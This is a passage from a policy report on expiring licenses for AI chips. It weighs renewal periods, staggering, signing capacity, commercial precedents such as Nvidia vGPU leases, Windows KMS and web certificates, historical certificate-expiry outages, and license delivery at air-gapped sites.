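Staggering the renewal dates halves the computation that the chips can still do after a refusal. Each chip has 15 days left on average, so 100,000 H100s could complete 51 percent of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run instead of all of it. If the chips renew two-thirds of the way through the license period, the figure is 68 percent. The authorizer would have to reject unusually early requests, because otherwise the owner could renew all the chips on one day and undo the staggering.

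Losing chips one at a time is especially disruptive for training. The chips working on one model exchange results at every step, so when one chip stops, the whole job stops until the software removes that chip and restarts from the last saved copy. No run could continue if this happened every 26 seconds. But the owner can predict the expiry dates and remove each day's expiring chips together that morning, with one planned restart a day.

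The authorizer can make this harder by mixing the expiry dates within each server. H100s usually come eight to a server. If their dates are random and the owner can use only complete servers, a server lasts one-ninth of the period on average, or 3.3 days, and the cluster completes only about 11 percent of the run. An owner would probably do better than that by swapping chips between servers or running some servers with seven chips.

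Staggered expiry dates also affect honest owners. If the renewal system breaks, a few chips stop first and the rest keep running until their own licenses expire. This helps a business that rents out chips separately, but a company using the whole cluster to train one model is interrupted sooner.

### What limits short periods

The shorter the license period, the more licenses the authorizer has to sign. In the embedded-block design, each block needs its own license. Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licenses a day for each block, which requires about 23,000 signatures a second. Computers can sign that fast, but the equipment that holds the private key has to be online all day, where attackers can try to reach it. With monthly numbered licenses, the authorizer could keep the key offline and sign licenses in batches.

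Human review is harder to scale up. Suppose there are 1,000 chip owners and an official spends an hour on each renewal. Monthly renewals would take about six full-time reviewers, but daily renewals would take about 180. Daily renewals would therefore have to be automatic, which Al Ramiah and colleagues expect would be possible in normal times. An authorizer could still inspect each owner's records every month and let a computer issue daily licenses in between.

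The renewal service also has to be very reliable. A daily license renewed at two-thirds of its life has an 8-hour margin. A 12-hour outage would stop about a quarter of the chips, and a 24-hour outage would stop them all. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year, which is enough to stop some chips if the downtime comes all at once. Weekly licenses would survive any of these outages, but a margin doesn't help embedded blocks that restart during an outage.

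Missed renewals on individual chips seem less serious than an outage of the renewal service. Over a 29-day run, 100,000 chips with daily licenses need 2.9 million renewals. If one in a million fails even after repeated attempts, the run stops about three times. With 30-day licenses, the chance of even one stop is about one in ten. If each stop wastes half an hour, three stops waste about 0.2 percent of the run. Large runs have to cope with faulty hardware anyway. A day-long outage could waste 16 hours, or 2.3 percent of the run.

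The firmware design faces a stricter limit, because every license uses up at least one of the tens or hundreds of write-once bits that Petrie guesses are free. Over a five-year life:

| Spare bits | Shortest average license |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 500 | 3.7 days |
| 1,825 | 1 day |

Every new record has to change at least one bit, and no bit can change twice, so no encoding allows more new records than there are bits.

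Restarts use up more bits, because the firmware chip loses the rest of its license each time. If a chip with 100 spare bits restarts at random about once a month, its licenses must last about 28 days, instead of the 18 that would be enough without restarts, for the memory to survive five years. Restarts also use up bits in the embedded block with a stored counter. Petrie gives it 2,000 bits for daily licenses, which leaves 175 for restarts over five years, or 35 a year if each one uses up a full license.

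Chips that use random nonces avoid this limit. Designers could also combine license periods on one chip, as Petrie does with daily and monthly blocks. The chip would then normally stop when a daily license ran out, with the monthly blocks as a slower backup.

### How much rests on guesses

The peak speeds come from Nvidia's specifications, but the 40 percent utilization is an assumption. At 30 percent, 100,000 H100s would need 39 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and at 50 percent they would need 23. A 30-day license would cover about three-quarters of the run at 30 percent utilization and all of it at 50 percent, so it would be too long in both cases. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times.

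The five-year life, the two-thirds renewal point, the review times, the number of owners and the failure rate of one in a million are all guesses. The least certain technical input is the number of spare bits. Petrie's range for it allows licenses lasting anywhere from a few days to half a year, and a manufacturer could remove this uncertainty by publishing the number. The most important guess is the time needed to detect a violation, because if detection takes a month, shortening the license from seven days to one achieves very little.

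### The dispute over short and long periods

The strongest case for short license periods is the risk of sudden danger. If researchers discover that a common training method produces dangerous models, a government might want all large training runs to stop within a week, but chips with a 90-day stock of licenses could keep running. Petrie's firmware paper says that the authorizer should choose the number of licenses per chip to limit the burden on owners "while retaining the ability to halt AI chip usage in an emergency".

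Deterring smuggling and theft doesn't require such short licenses. A new chip that would otherwise last five years loses 95 percent of its useful life if its license expires in 90 days and can't be renewed, and 99.6 percent if it expires in seven. Either loss should eliminate most of the resale market, although the first months of a new chip's life are worth more than the last. An authorizer interested only in export controls could choose 90 days and avoid most of the problems above.

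Owners object to depending on anyone else's permission at all. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It warns that such switches create single points of failure and would help hackers. Nvidia published the statement in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reject the idea as firmly as possible.

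Nvidia mainly objects to controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge or consent. The terms of an expiring license can be fully disclosed to the owner in advance, but the argument about a single point of failure still applies. An attacker could take the renewal service offline or, as Petrie warns in the embedded-block paper, permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the signing keys. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

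The license period determines how long the authorizer has to recover before chips start to stop. The first chips would stop after 8 hours with a daily license, but would run for at least 30 days with a 90-day license. Nvidia's objection is therefore much stronger against short licenses than long ones. Nvidia also mentions hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems, which nobody would want to stop over a missed renewal. CNAS would mainly apply licensing to specialized data center chips, which should exclude most of this equipment.

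Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave the authorities a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, replies that checking a chip's location is fundamentally different from a decryption backdoor. The same reply works for licenses, which don't need access to an owner's data, but it doesn't address the complaint about central control.

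Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many governments would refuse to give another country such power over them. A shorter license period would increase that power, since a foreign authorizer could shut down a country's data centers before the country had time to negotiate or find other chips.

Sharing the power may not solve this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing through operating licenses. The blocs would rarely use it, but countries that were behind could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share technology. The license period would then also be the time available to settle a dispute before the chips stopped. The same paper warns that a state could secretly find a way around the restrictions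 and then refuse to sign any change to the rules. If that state could also veto renewals, it could stop everyone else's chips and keep its own running, and with daily licenses the others would have a day to respond.

A more radical alternative is to have no expiry. Petrie and colleagues note that hardware that only verifies what owners do would give states no new coercive power. Other states could still put pressure on violators, but the violators' chips would keep working.

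### Long licenses for some, short ones for others

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might introduce licensing for less trusted actors, or introduce it later if the risks justify it. An authorizer could extend this idea by giving trusted owners 90-day licenses and everyone else seven-day licenses. This would spare many businesses frequent renewals, but how trusted an owner is doesn't reliably indicate how much damage the authorizer would need to prevent by refusing to renew a license. The companies with the best records may also have the largest clusters, and a government could order a trusted company to break an agreement.

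The number of chips an owner has is a better guide to how long a license should last. An owner with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a 90-day license creates almost no risk of a forbidden run at that scale. An owner with 100,000 might receive weekly licenses. The authorizer would then have to watch for small owners pooling their chips and large owners splitting theirs among subsidiaries.

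Another proposal is to use long licenses in normal times and shorten them in a crisis, as the flexible-guarantee design allows for firmware updates. But the authorizer can shorten only the next license. If it announces weekly licenses today, an owner with a fresh 90-day license can ignore them for 90 days, or 120 if licenses add up. Cooperative owners might switch early, but the authorizer is worried about the others. It therefore has to make the change at least one full license period before the shorter licenses are needed, and the largest clusters probably need short licenses all the time.

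CNAS suggests that governments could install the mechanisms and leave them unused until needed. This has the same problem, because if a chip starts without an expiry date, its owner can refuse the update that introduces one. A chip would have to start with a license, perhaps for a year, or be subject to a rule requiring regular firmware updates.

### Slowing down before stopping

When a renewal is late, a chip could lose performance gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Nvidia already takes a similar approach with its virtual GPU software, which lets virtual desktops use its chips. Where software enforces the license, a desktop that can't get one runs at full capacity for 20 minutes and then loses performance. The RAND proposal also avoids a complete stop, but it cuts performance straight to 1 percent.

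An AI chip could slow down in stages. Suppose a weekly license expires and the chip runs at half speed for a week, then at 10 percent for 30 days, and then stops. The extra use, measured in days at full speed, is

(0.5 × 7) + (0.1 × 30) = 6.5 days.

The worst residual use rises from 7 days to 13.5 if new licenses replace old ones, but the owner has 37 more days to fix the problem before everything stops. A plain 13.5-day license would allow the same amount of computing but give only 6.5 extra days. The 37 days are worth the additional residual use for an owner whose chips answer customers' questions or run a hospital's software, since a slow service is usually much better than none.

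Computing time during the slowdown is less useful for training, which helps the authorizer. The chips in a large run wait for one another at every step, so a few slow ones can hold back the whole cluster until the owner removes them. But 6.5 extra days is still a lot for the largest clusters. On 100,000 B200s, it would allow another half of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run, so the authorizer would have to shorten the full-speed period or make the slowdown steeper for those owners.

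## Renewal periods in service and what happened when renewal failed

Some commercial systems already require machines to renew a permission at regular intervals, and their operators have chosen periods from ten minutes to half a year. None of these systems controls AI chips for a government, but together they cover many millions of machines. Some have failed publicly, and those failures give a better idea of what goes wrong than a guessed failure rate would.

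### Nvidia's leases for virtual GPUs

The closest system in service is Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines (computers simulated in software). By default, a virtual machine borrows a license from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. Customers can instead have it borrow the license when a user logs in and return it when the user logs out, according to Nvidia.

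According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a license lasts one day by default, though the customer can choose a period from ten minutes to seven days. A machine first tries to renew after about 15 percent of that period, or 3.6 hours into a one-day license, which leaves more than 20 hours to retry. If the server stopped renewing licenses at a random moment, a machine with a one-day license would have about 22 hours left on average, compared with 12 if it renewed only at expiry. Nvidia has little reason to mind, because ten more hours of unpaid use cost it almost nothing.

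After an unlicensed machine has run at full speed for 20 minutes, the software caps the display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. Documents are still just about readable at that rate, but most AI software for Nvidia chips needs CUDA, so the second stage stops most AI work. Performance returns once the machine gets a license, although some programs may need restarting. In a sample log in the guide, a machine that couldn't reach its server tried again every 12 to 18 seconds and got a license 71 seconds after the first failure.

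Both delays count from when the machine starts, so a restart presumably gives it another 20 minutes at full speed. That hardly matters for a virtual desktop, but an AI chip with a grace period would have to record that the period had been used. That record would need the same protection against rollback as the record of used licenses.

Crashes cause a different problem. A machine that loses power can't return its license, so the server keeps the license reserved until the lease ends. Nvidia (2025) warns that automated test systems, which often switch machines off abruptly, can use up all of a customer's licenses this way. It advises shorter leases. (The warning gives the waiting time as seven days, which is the longest lease in the guide and not the default, so it may predate the one-day setting.)

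An administrator can also release a lease by hand, but Nvidia limits individual releases to 10 percent of the server's licenses a day. Bulk releases have a separate limit of five, after which the customer needs a reset from Nvidia's website. Nvidia doesn't explain the limits, but they may be meant to stop customers from reporting working machines as dead and reusing their licenses to run more machines than they have paid for. Similarly, if a chip owner asked to replace a license lost in a power cut, the authorizer couldn't be sure that the license was really lost.

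In most other respects Nvidia trusts its customers. They set the length of the lease on their own machines, and the server recognizes each machine by its network address, which they can also set. For some uses, only the contract requires a license, and Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ* says that in those cases the machine doesn't borrow one and its performance isn't limited. Nvidia does check clocks, and refuses a license when the machine's clock differs from the server's by more than ten minutes. It also supplies a license server for networks with no outside connection.

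The system shows that GPU users will accept a daily renewal that runs in the background, but it provides much less evidence about whether a customer who controlled the machine could bypass the renewal.

### Microsoft's 180 days

Microsoft chose a far longer period for organizations that run Windows on many computers. Under its Key Management Service (KMS), each computer must periodically contact an activation server on the organization's own network. An activation lasts 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Activate clients running Windows*. The computer tries to renew every seven days, and if an attempt fails, it retries every two hours. Each successful renewal resets the period to 180 days, according to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation*.

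A Windows computer that renews normally always has between 173 and 180 days left, so it could fail more than 2,000 attempts in a row before its activation ran out. It would then have another 30 days before entering "notification mode", at least in the versions of Windows covered by an undated Microsoft page. In that mode, Windows shows reminders but keeps running. New computers also start with a 30-day grace period.

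These settings suit a software seller because a laptop can spend months away from the office without trouble, and a company that stops paying will eventually see reminders. They would be useless for halting AI training. If renewal were refused at a random moment, 100,000 H100s would have about 176 days left, enough for six runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the speed assumed earlier.

Other sellers have chosen periods in between. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*, a help page for its industrial software, gives a default of 21 days and an allowed range of 7 to 54 days. Sellers probably set these periods by weighing what a mistaken stop would cost the customer against what unpaid use would cost the seller. Both costs are modest and fairly easy to estimate. An authorizer enforcing a treaty would have to weigh a mistaken stop against a danger that nobody can put a dollar figure on, so it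 can't simply copy a commercial default.

### Intel's locked processor features

Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent that RAND cited, was closer to the hardware than either of these. Intel planned it for its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, where the locked features included accelerators for encryption and for moving and analyzing data.

Of the two ways to pay, only the use-based license resembles a license that expires, and its record is short. Intel archived the code in November 2025. It has also removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware, which relied on reporting by the Linux news site Phoronix. Tom's Hardware concludes that Intel has abandoned the program and that its next Xeon processors won't include it.

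Servers often outlast the manufacturer's interest in a product line. A customer who paid once may never need Intel again, but a chip that needs regular renewal depends on its authorizer for its whole working life. If a manufacturer lost interest in AI chip licensing or went bankrupt, another organization would have to take over the keys and the renewal service. An agreement that requires licenses would need to name that successor in advance.

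### Web certificates

The largest experiment with shorter validity periods is on the web. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed message that links the site's name to a public key. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every certificate expires. After that, the site's own computers keep working, but browsers warn visitors that the connection isn't secure, and many programs refuse to connect.

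An authority can also revoke a certificate early, for example because a thief has copied the site's private key. Revocation is the web's version of an off signal, and it has the weakness described earlier, that it works only if the message gets through. For years, the usual way to check for revocation was for the browser to query the certificate authority. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have cut people off from every site it served. An attacker who controlled the victim's connection could therefore defeat the check by blocking the answer. In 2015, Yabing Liu and colleagues found that mobile browsers never checked for revocation.

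A certificate expires whether or not a message gets through, so the industry has relied more and more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, adopted the current schedule in April 2025 after Apple proposed it. The schedule shortens the time for which authorities can rely on a check that the applicant controls the site's name before they must repeat it.

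| Certificates issued from | Longest validity | Longest reuse of a check on the name |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Apple argued for shorter certificate lifetimes partly because revocation works poorly, and partly because a certificate records facts that were true on the day of the check and go out of date as domain names change hands. Supporters also wanted to push site owners to automate renewal, so that the whole web could replace its certificates quickly if somebody broke a common form of cryptography.

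As the last column of the table shows, by 2029 an authority will have to repeat its check for almost every renewal, although a certificate can outlast the check behind it by more than a month. A chip authorizer that inspected owners monthly and let a computer issue daily licenses in between could instead renew a license up to 30 times on a single inspection. The schedules differ because a computer can confirm control of a web address in seconds, while nobody has a test that is as quick and easy for whether an owner is secretly training a forbidden model.

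Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, has gone furthest in shortening certificate lifetimes. It started in 2015 with 90-day certificates, when periods of a year or more were normal, and plans to reduce its default to 45 days by 2028. It also offers certificates that last 160 hours (just under seven days), usually called six-day certificates. It issued the first in February 2025 and opened them to everyone in January 2026. They contain no revocation information because a certificate would nearly have expired by the time news of its revocation spread. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt switched off the service that browsers used to check whether a certificate had been revoked.

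Certbot, a common renewal program, renews most certificates when a third of their life is left, but renews those valid for less than ten days at the halfway point. The time these systems leave between renewal and expiry differs more than one would expect from their validity periods.

| System | Validity period | First attempt to renew | Renewal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia virtual GPU, default | 1 day | about 3.6 hours | about 20 hours |
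| Let's Encrypt, short-lived | 6 days 16 hours | 3 days 8 hours | 3 days 8 hours |
| Let's Encrypt, original | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Microsoft KMS | 180 days | 7 days | 173 days |

In 2019, Google proposed limiting certificates to about a year, and most of the certificate authorities that voted rejected the proposal. Their customers complained of extra work for little extra security, especially on equipment such as older network devices, where someone has to install each certificate by hand. Apple then announced that its browser would reject certificates that lasted longer anyway, and the rest of the industry followed. In 2025, no member of the forum voted against the cut to 47 days, though a few authorities abstained. By then, automating renewal had become easier, and certificate authorities had started selling tools for it.

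The complaint about manual equipment is still fair. A site that replaces a certificate once a year will have to do so about eight times a year from 2029. Let's Encrypt keeps six-day certificates optional because many of its users aren't ready to rely on renewal working every few days.

Data on renewal failures is poor. CyberArk, a security company that sells certificate management and so profits from alarm about outages, reported in 2025 that 72 percent of the organizations it surveyed had at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year. The figure doesn't show how long the outages lasted or how long the certificates were valid. It does suggest that many organizations couldn't renew reliably even when the limit on certificate lifetimes was still 398 days. The cut to 200 days is too recent to show whether outages have become more common.

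The evidence on capacity is better. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt was issuing about ten million certificates on a busy day, with a small staff and almost no human review. A million chips with daily numbered licenses would need a tenth of that. The embedded-block design would need two billion signatures a day, 200 times Let's Encrypt's volume, although each chip could send its requests together.

Website certificates differ from chip licenses in two ways that limit the comparison. First, a website whose certificate authority breaks down can get a certificate from another one, often within minutes, whereas the owner of a licensed chip would have only one authorizer unless a treaty created several. Second, visitors' browsers check the date on a website's certificate, and visitors want the check to work. A dishonest site owner can't interfere with millions of other people's browsers, but an AI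 chip would check its own license in the building of someone who might want the check to fail.

### Four failures

At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data connections, and many also had trouble with calls and texts. The fault affected about 32 million people, including some seven million customers of companies that used O2's network. 4G service didn't fully return until early the next day. Ericsson, which supplied the equipment, traced the fault to an expired certificate in the software of the nodes that connect phones to the data network.

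The same software failed in other countries at the same time. In Japan, the failure affected about 30 million SoftBank lines, and the company restored service in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version. SoftBank said it had been running the faulty version for nine months and that operators in 11 countries had been affected. Spare equipment doesn't help with this kind of fault if it runs the same software with the same expiry date.

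VMware's failure ten years earlier was a license fault in the strict sense. The company makes ESX, software that runs virtual machines on servers, and had put an end date in test versions so that customers couldn't use them indefinitely. Programmers forgot to remove the date from a finished update, which VMware released in late July 2008. On 12 August, servers with the update began refusing to start virtual machines, though those already running continued to work. VMware released a corrected version within about a day, and its chief executive, Paul Maritz, apologized. The company doesn't appear to have published the number of customers affected, but many had probably not installed the update, which was only about two weeks old.

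While they waited, customers could get their machines running by setting the server's clock back to before 12 August, as VMware itself recommended. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it also defeated a calendar license in a few minutes with no special equipment.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, requires a signature on every add-on, such as an ad blocker or password manager. Shortly after midnight UTC on 4 May 2019, a certificate that all these signatures depended on expired. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, so they stopped working for some people at once and for others over the following hours. Mozilla didn't say how many people lost add-ons, but nearly everyone who used them was at risk. Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox and protects its users' anonymity, lost the add-on that blocks dangerous scripts.

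Mozilla began sending out a repair within about half a day and released a corrected browser on 5 May. Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, explained that it took that long because the key needed to sign a replacement certificate was offline in a secure place, and an engineer had to drive there. The first replacement certificates also weren't quite right, and each took an hour or more to test. An authorizer that kept its signing key offline, as monthly licenses would allow, could expect similar delays in an emergency unless it practiced the procedure.

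More recently, on 9 March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast, a 2015 consumer device that plays internet video on a television, stopped accepting video from phones. Outside developers found that a certificate with a ten-year life had expired. Google started sending a fix a few days later and, in the meantime, told owners not to reset the device. Those who had already reset it had to wait longer, because a reset Chromecast couldn't receive the fix until it completed its setup, which it couldn't do.

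### What the failures had in common

In each case, an expiry date set months or years earlier passed without anyone preparing for it. Forgetfulness explains only part of this. Mozilla's review found that the responsible team knew when the certificate would expire. They thought Firefox ignored the date, because it ignored the dates on another kind of certificate used for add-ons, and nobody had tested what would happen.

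None of these expiries was part of a routine. Ericsson's software had been in service for less than a year, and the Chromecast certificate had never needed replacing. This complicates the case for long licenses. A 90-day license gives an owner more time to deal with a failed renewal than a daily one, but a fault in daily renewal shows up within hours, while the people who set up the system still remember how it works. Operators may need to worry most about the credential with the longest renewal period, because nobody has ever had to renew it.

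For AI chips, an expiry date outside the license could stop renewals. Suppose every chip has its own daily license with its own end date, but all the chips also rely on a ten-year certificate for the authorizer's signing key. When the certificate expires, every chip will reject every new license, even if the authorizer has staggered the renewals. The designs that put a bare public key in write-once memory avoid this date, because the key has no expiry. Firmware certificates, the renewal website and the authorizer's internal systems would still have their own expiry dates, and someone would have to list and test them.

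The repairs were also harder because the fault had disabled some of the usual tools. Administrators normally empty a VMware server for maintenance by moving its virtual machines to another server, but the expired code blocked those moves. Firefox rejected the signatures on ordinary add-on updates, so Mozilla used a channel meant for experiments on volunteers, which many privacy-conscious users had turned off. The O2 case fits this pattern less well because Ericsson's engineers could still reach and replace the software, although it took them most of a day.

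After its license expires, a chip should therefore still be able to check a new license, install signed firmware and report what is wrong. If the license checker depends on a part of the chip that expiry switches off, a late license can't restore the chip. The renewal software also shouldn't run on the licensed chips or on anything that needs them.

The repair times give a rough test of the margins calculated earlier. Mozilla took about half a day to start its repair, VMware and O2 about a day each, and Google several days. A daily license with an 8-hour margin wouldn't have survived any of these delays. A weekly license with a margin of 2 days 8 hours would have survived all but Google's. These four well-known failures are a biased sample, because people rarely write about short renewal server outages. But the margin is meant to cover failures like these, and the companies had strong reasons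 to fix them quickly.

### Owners who don't want the check to work

Almost everyone in these cases wanted renewal to succeed. O2 wanted working phones, and Firefox users wanted their add-ons back. These cases can help an authorizer decide how much margin an honest owner needs, how to monitor expiry dates and how to run the service. They provide very little evidence about an owner who deliberately stops requesting renewal and looks for a way to keep the chips running.

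Windows activation is the exception, because many people want to use Windows without paying. For many years they have been able to download programs that imitate an organization's activation server, and Windows renews as usual. Microsoft's security software treats these programs as hacking tools. Users need only control over their own computer, not a laboratory or knowledge of cryptography.

The chip designs block imitation servers, since a chip would accept a license only with a signature that such a server couldn't produce. Microsoft had less reason to block them, because it could tolerate some piracy by individuals as long as large companies, which fear audits and lawsuits, kept paying. A treaty authorizer couldn't be as tolerant, because its main worry would be a few very large chip owners, some of them governments that no court could easily punish.

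VMware's customers also showed how easily users can bypass the expiry date on a license. They set their clocks back in an emergency, on VMware's instructions, but the software couldn't distinguish this from setting a clock back to get another month without paying.

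## Practice at disconnected and air-gapped sites

Most of the renewals described so far happen over a network, usually without anyone noticing. But some AI chips run at air-gapped sites, where the operator has deliberately removed every outside connection. These sites still have to renew software licenses and encryption keys, and their methods give some idea of which chip designs they could accept.

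### Which AI sites are disconnected

Most known examples belong to governments. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on a version of its cloud that customers run in their own buildings with no link to Google or the internet. NATO signed a contract for the same air-gapped system that November. Amazon said that month that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, partly in its Secret and Top Secret data centers, with construction starting in 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer, which runs an OpenAI model, to a classified network in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

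Disconnected and air-gapped sites are cut off from the public internet but not always from one another. A classified network can connect many buildings over encrypted lines, so one office could collect chip licenses and distribute them to every building. A stand-alone laboratory, a ship or a base abroad may have to collect its own.

AI companies have a different reason for isolation. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most capable models' weights. The Financial Times reported two months later that OpenAI kept much of its proprietary technology on computers isolated from other networks. No leading company appears to have said that it trains its largest models on a fully air-gapped cluster, so for now renewing licenses across an air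 gap is mostly a problem for governments. More companies would face it if they adopted stricter protection for weights.

### Couriers, one-way links and local servers

At a fully isolated site, staff carry data in on disks or memory sticks after scanning them for malicious software. Carrying data out is usually harder, because someone has to confirm that the disk contains no secrets.

Other sites use a data diode, a link with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so that data physically can't flow back. Classified networks usually point the diode inward to receive software updates and news without leaking anything. Nuclear power plants often point it outward, so that engineers elsewhere can read the plant's sensors but an attacker can't send it commands. An inward diode could deliver numbered licenses, but challenge-response licenses need a request to go out and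 a reply to come back, and a single diode can carry only one of the two.

A site can also keep a local server that holds licenses for all its machines, as Nvidia's virtual GPU customers do. This server, the Delegated License Service, does not connect to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *License System User Guide*, an administrator downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and uploads it to the server by hand. The machines then borrow licenses from the server over the site's own network. A machine with no network connection can use a license file installed directly on it.

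The file lasts three years from the day of the download. Nvidia's *Delegated License Service User Guide* gives the same period. Nvidia introduced this limit with release 3.4 of the system and describes it as a security enhancement. At an isolated site, each machine renews with the local server every day by default, but the server needs a new file only every three years. If Nvidia stopped issuing files to a customer at a random moment, the customer's current file would have 18 months left on average.

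For an AI chip, only the longer of the two periods matters to an authorizer. Daily renewal from a server in the owner's building offers no protection if the owner can keep the server running for years. In three years of constant use, 10,000 H100s could complete nearly four training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A single fault in the server can also stop everything. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine servers so that another takes over if one fails, and warns that when one of a pair fails, the survivor becomes a single point of failure. Nvidia also tells administrators in its guide to set the host computer's clock accurately, preferably from a network time service, which at an air-gapped site also belongs to the site.

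### Military encryption keys

Armed forces have delivered expiring permissions to isolated places for much longer than software companies. A military radio encrypts its messages with a secret key shared by everyone on the same network. Each key is valid for a fixed time, called a cryptoperiod, which can last a day, a week, a month or longer. When the cryptoperiod ends, every radio has to switch to the next key or lose contact with the others.

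In the United States, the National Security Agency produces most of these keys. For decades, they traveled as punched paper tape in sealed canisters, often with one segment per day. Today, a specialist usually downloads the keys to a handheld device such as the Simple Key Loader, carries it to the radio and transfers them by cable. A ship going to sea takes the keys for the coming months because weekly delivery may not be possible.

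The custodian, who is in charge of the keys, signs for each delivery and later reports that the expired keys have been destroyed. Like the signed proof of use in Petrie's firmware paper, these reports let the issuing office account for what it has handed out. They also depend on the custodian's honesty. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was the custodian on one of his ships, sold key lists to the Soviet Union. His spy ring operated from late 1967 until his arrest in 1985, and by a common estimate it helped the Soviets read more than a million messages. The fixed periods limited what each stolen list could unlock, but Walker's ring kept supplying new ones.

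Losing a stock of chip licenses would be much less dangerous than losing a stock of military encryption keys. Anyone who copies a key can read the messages, but a copied license only works on the chip it names, so a courier could carry licenses in an ordinary envelope. The military example is less helpful for judging the risk of cheating, because a ship's crew wants the same keys as the rest of the fleet and gains nothing from using an expired one, while the owner of a licensed chip might gain a great deal from a hidden stock of licenses.

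### The F-35's thirty days

The F-35 fighter depends on a central computer system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which manages maintenance, spare parts and mission planning but doesn't license the aircraft. Each squadron's server exchanges data with a national server, which connects to one central unit. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, owned that unit, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

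Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) reports that a squadron can operate for about 30 days without reaching the national server, storing its data and uploading it once the connection returns. *F-35 Chief*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program, went further. He said the aircraft could fly for 30 days without ALIS, the system he had called "the brains and blood" of the weapon a year earlier. Losing the link to the national server is a much smaller problem than losing the whole system, so the two statements support each other less than the matching number suggests.

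GAO didn't endorse either version. In its *F-35 Sustainment* (2016), officials say only that users can work offline during short losses of connection. The report warns that the US national server and the central unit had no backup, and that a failure of either could take the whole fleet offline. In 2018, GAO recommended that the program test the aircraft disconnected from ALIS for extended periods, and the Defense Department agreed. This suggests that thorough tests had not already established the 30 days.

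Working around ALIS takes a lot of labor. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, mechanics told GAO that they spent an average of 13 hours a day tracking parts outside the system because its records were unreliable. Pilots at one base had to copy classified data from the aircraft onto compact discs to move it to the classified network. They considered this a security risk. GAO (2020) later testified that inaccurate or missing data sometimes led ALIS to ground aircraft that were ready to fly.

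Chip licensing would have similar record errors. If an authorizer had the wrong identity numbers for 1 percent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site, perhaps because technicians had replaced faulty chips, 100 chips would receive licenses they couldn't use. A connected site could correct this in minutes, but an isolated one would have to wait for another delivery.

Mechanics in a disconnected F-35 squadron can choose to rely on paper for a while and keep the aircraft flying, though with less convenience and accuracy. Operators of a chip that halts when its license expires can't choose to keep it running. In March 2025, when Europeans worried that the US government could disable their aircraft remotely, the F-35 program office said there was no kill switch. They remained worried because their fleets still need American parts and software.

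### A site with 10,000 chips and a weekly courier

A hypothetical air-gapped site has 10,000 AI chips, all running constantly. A courier brings new licenses every Monday and takes away anything the site needs to send. Each license allows seven days of running time. The figures below are new calculations based on the published designs.

With numbered licenses, the courier brings 10,000 small files to the site, and nothing has to leave it. If each file is 200 bytes, they total 2 megabytes (MB), and a year's supply fits on a compact disc.

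If the authorizer wants proof of use, the site sends it signed statements from the chips, about 3 MB in total. Security staff can check nearly all of this data because they know the chips' identity numbers and can look up which licenses each chip has used. The signatures look like random data, which could hide a message, but some signature methods, including a common form of RSA, allow only one valid signature for each statement, so a valid signature has no room for hidden data. The authorizer still learns how heavily the site uses each chip, which a military site might consider secret.

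Challenge-response licenses need far more outgoing data. Petrie estimates 10 KB of nonces per chip, which corresponds to about 625 security blocks with a 16-byte nonce each. At that size, the site sends 100 MB. It sends 160 MB with the 1,000 blocks per chip that the same paper assumes elsewhere, and 1.6 GB with 10,000 blocks. The replies are larger because a typical signature is four times as long as a nonce, so the courier returns with at least 400 MB.

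The courier also has to wait on each visit while the staff load the new licenses, because a chip would reject its new license if it had already produced its next request.

### What could leave with the random numbers

Good encryption makes text indistinguishable from random numbers, so a security officer who inspects 100 MB of nonces can't tell, even with statistical tests, whether someone has replaced some of them with encrypted secrets.

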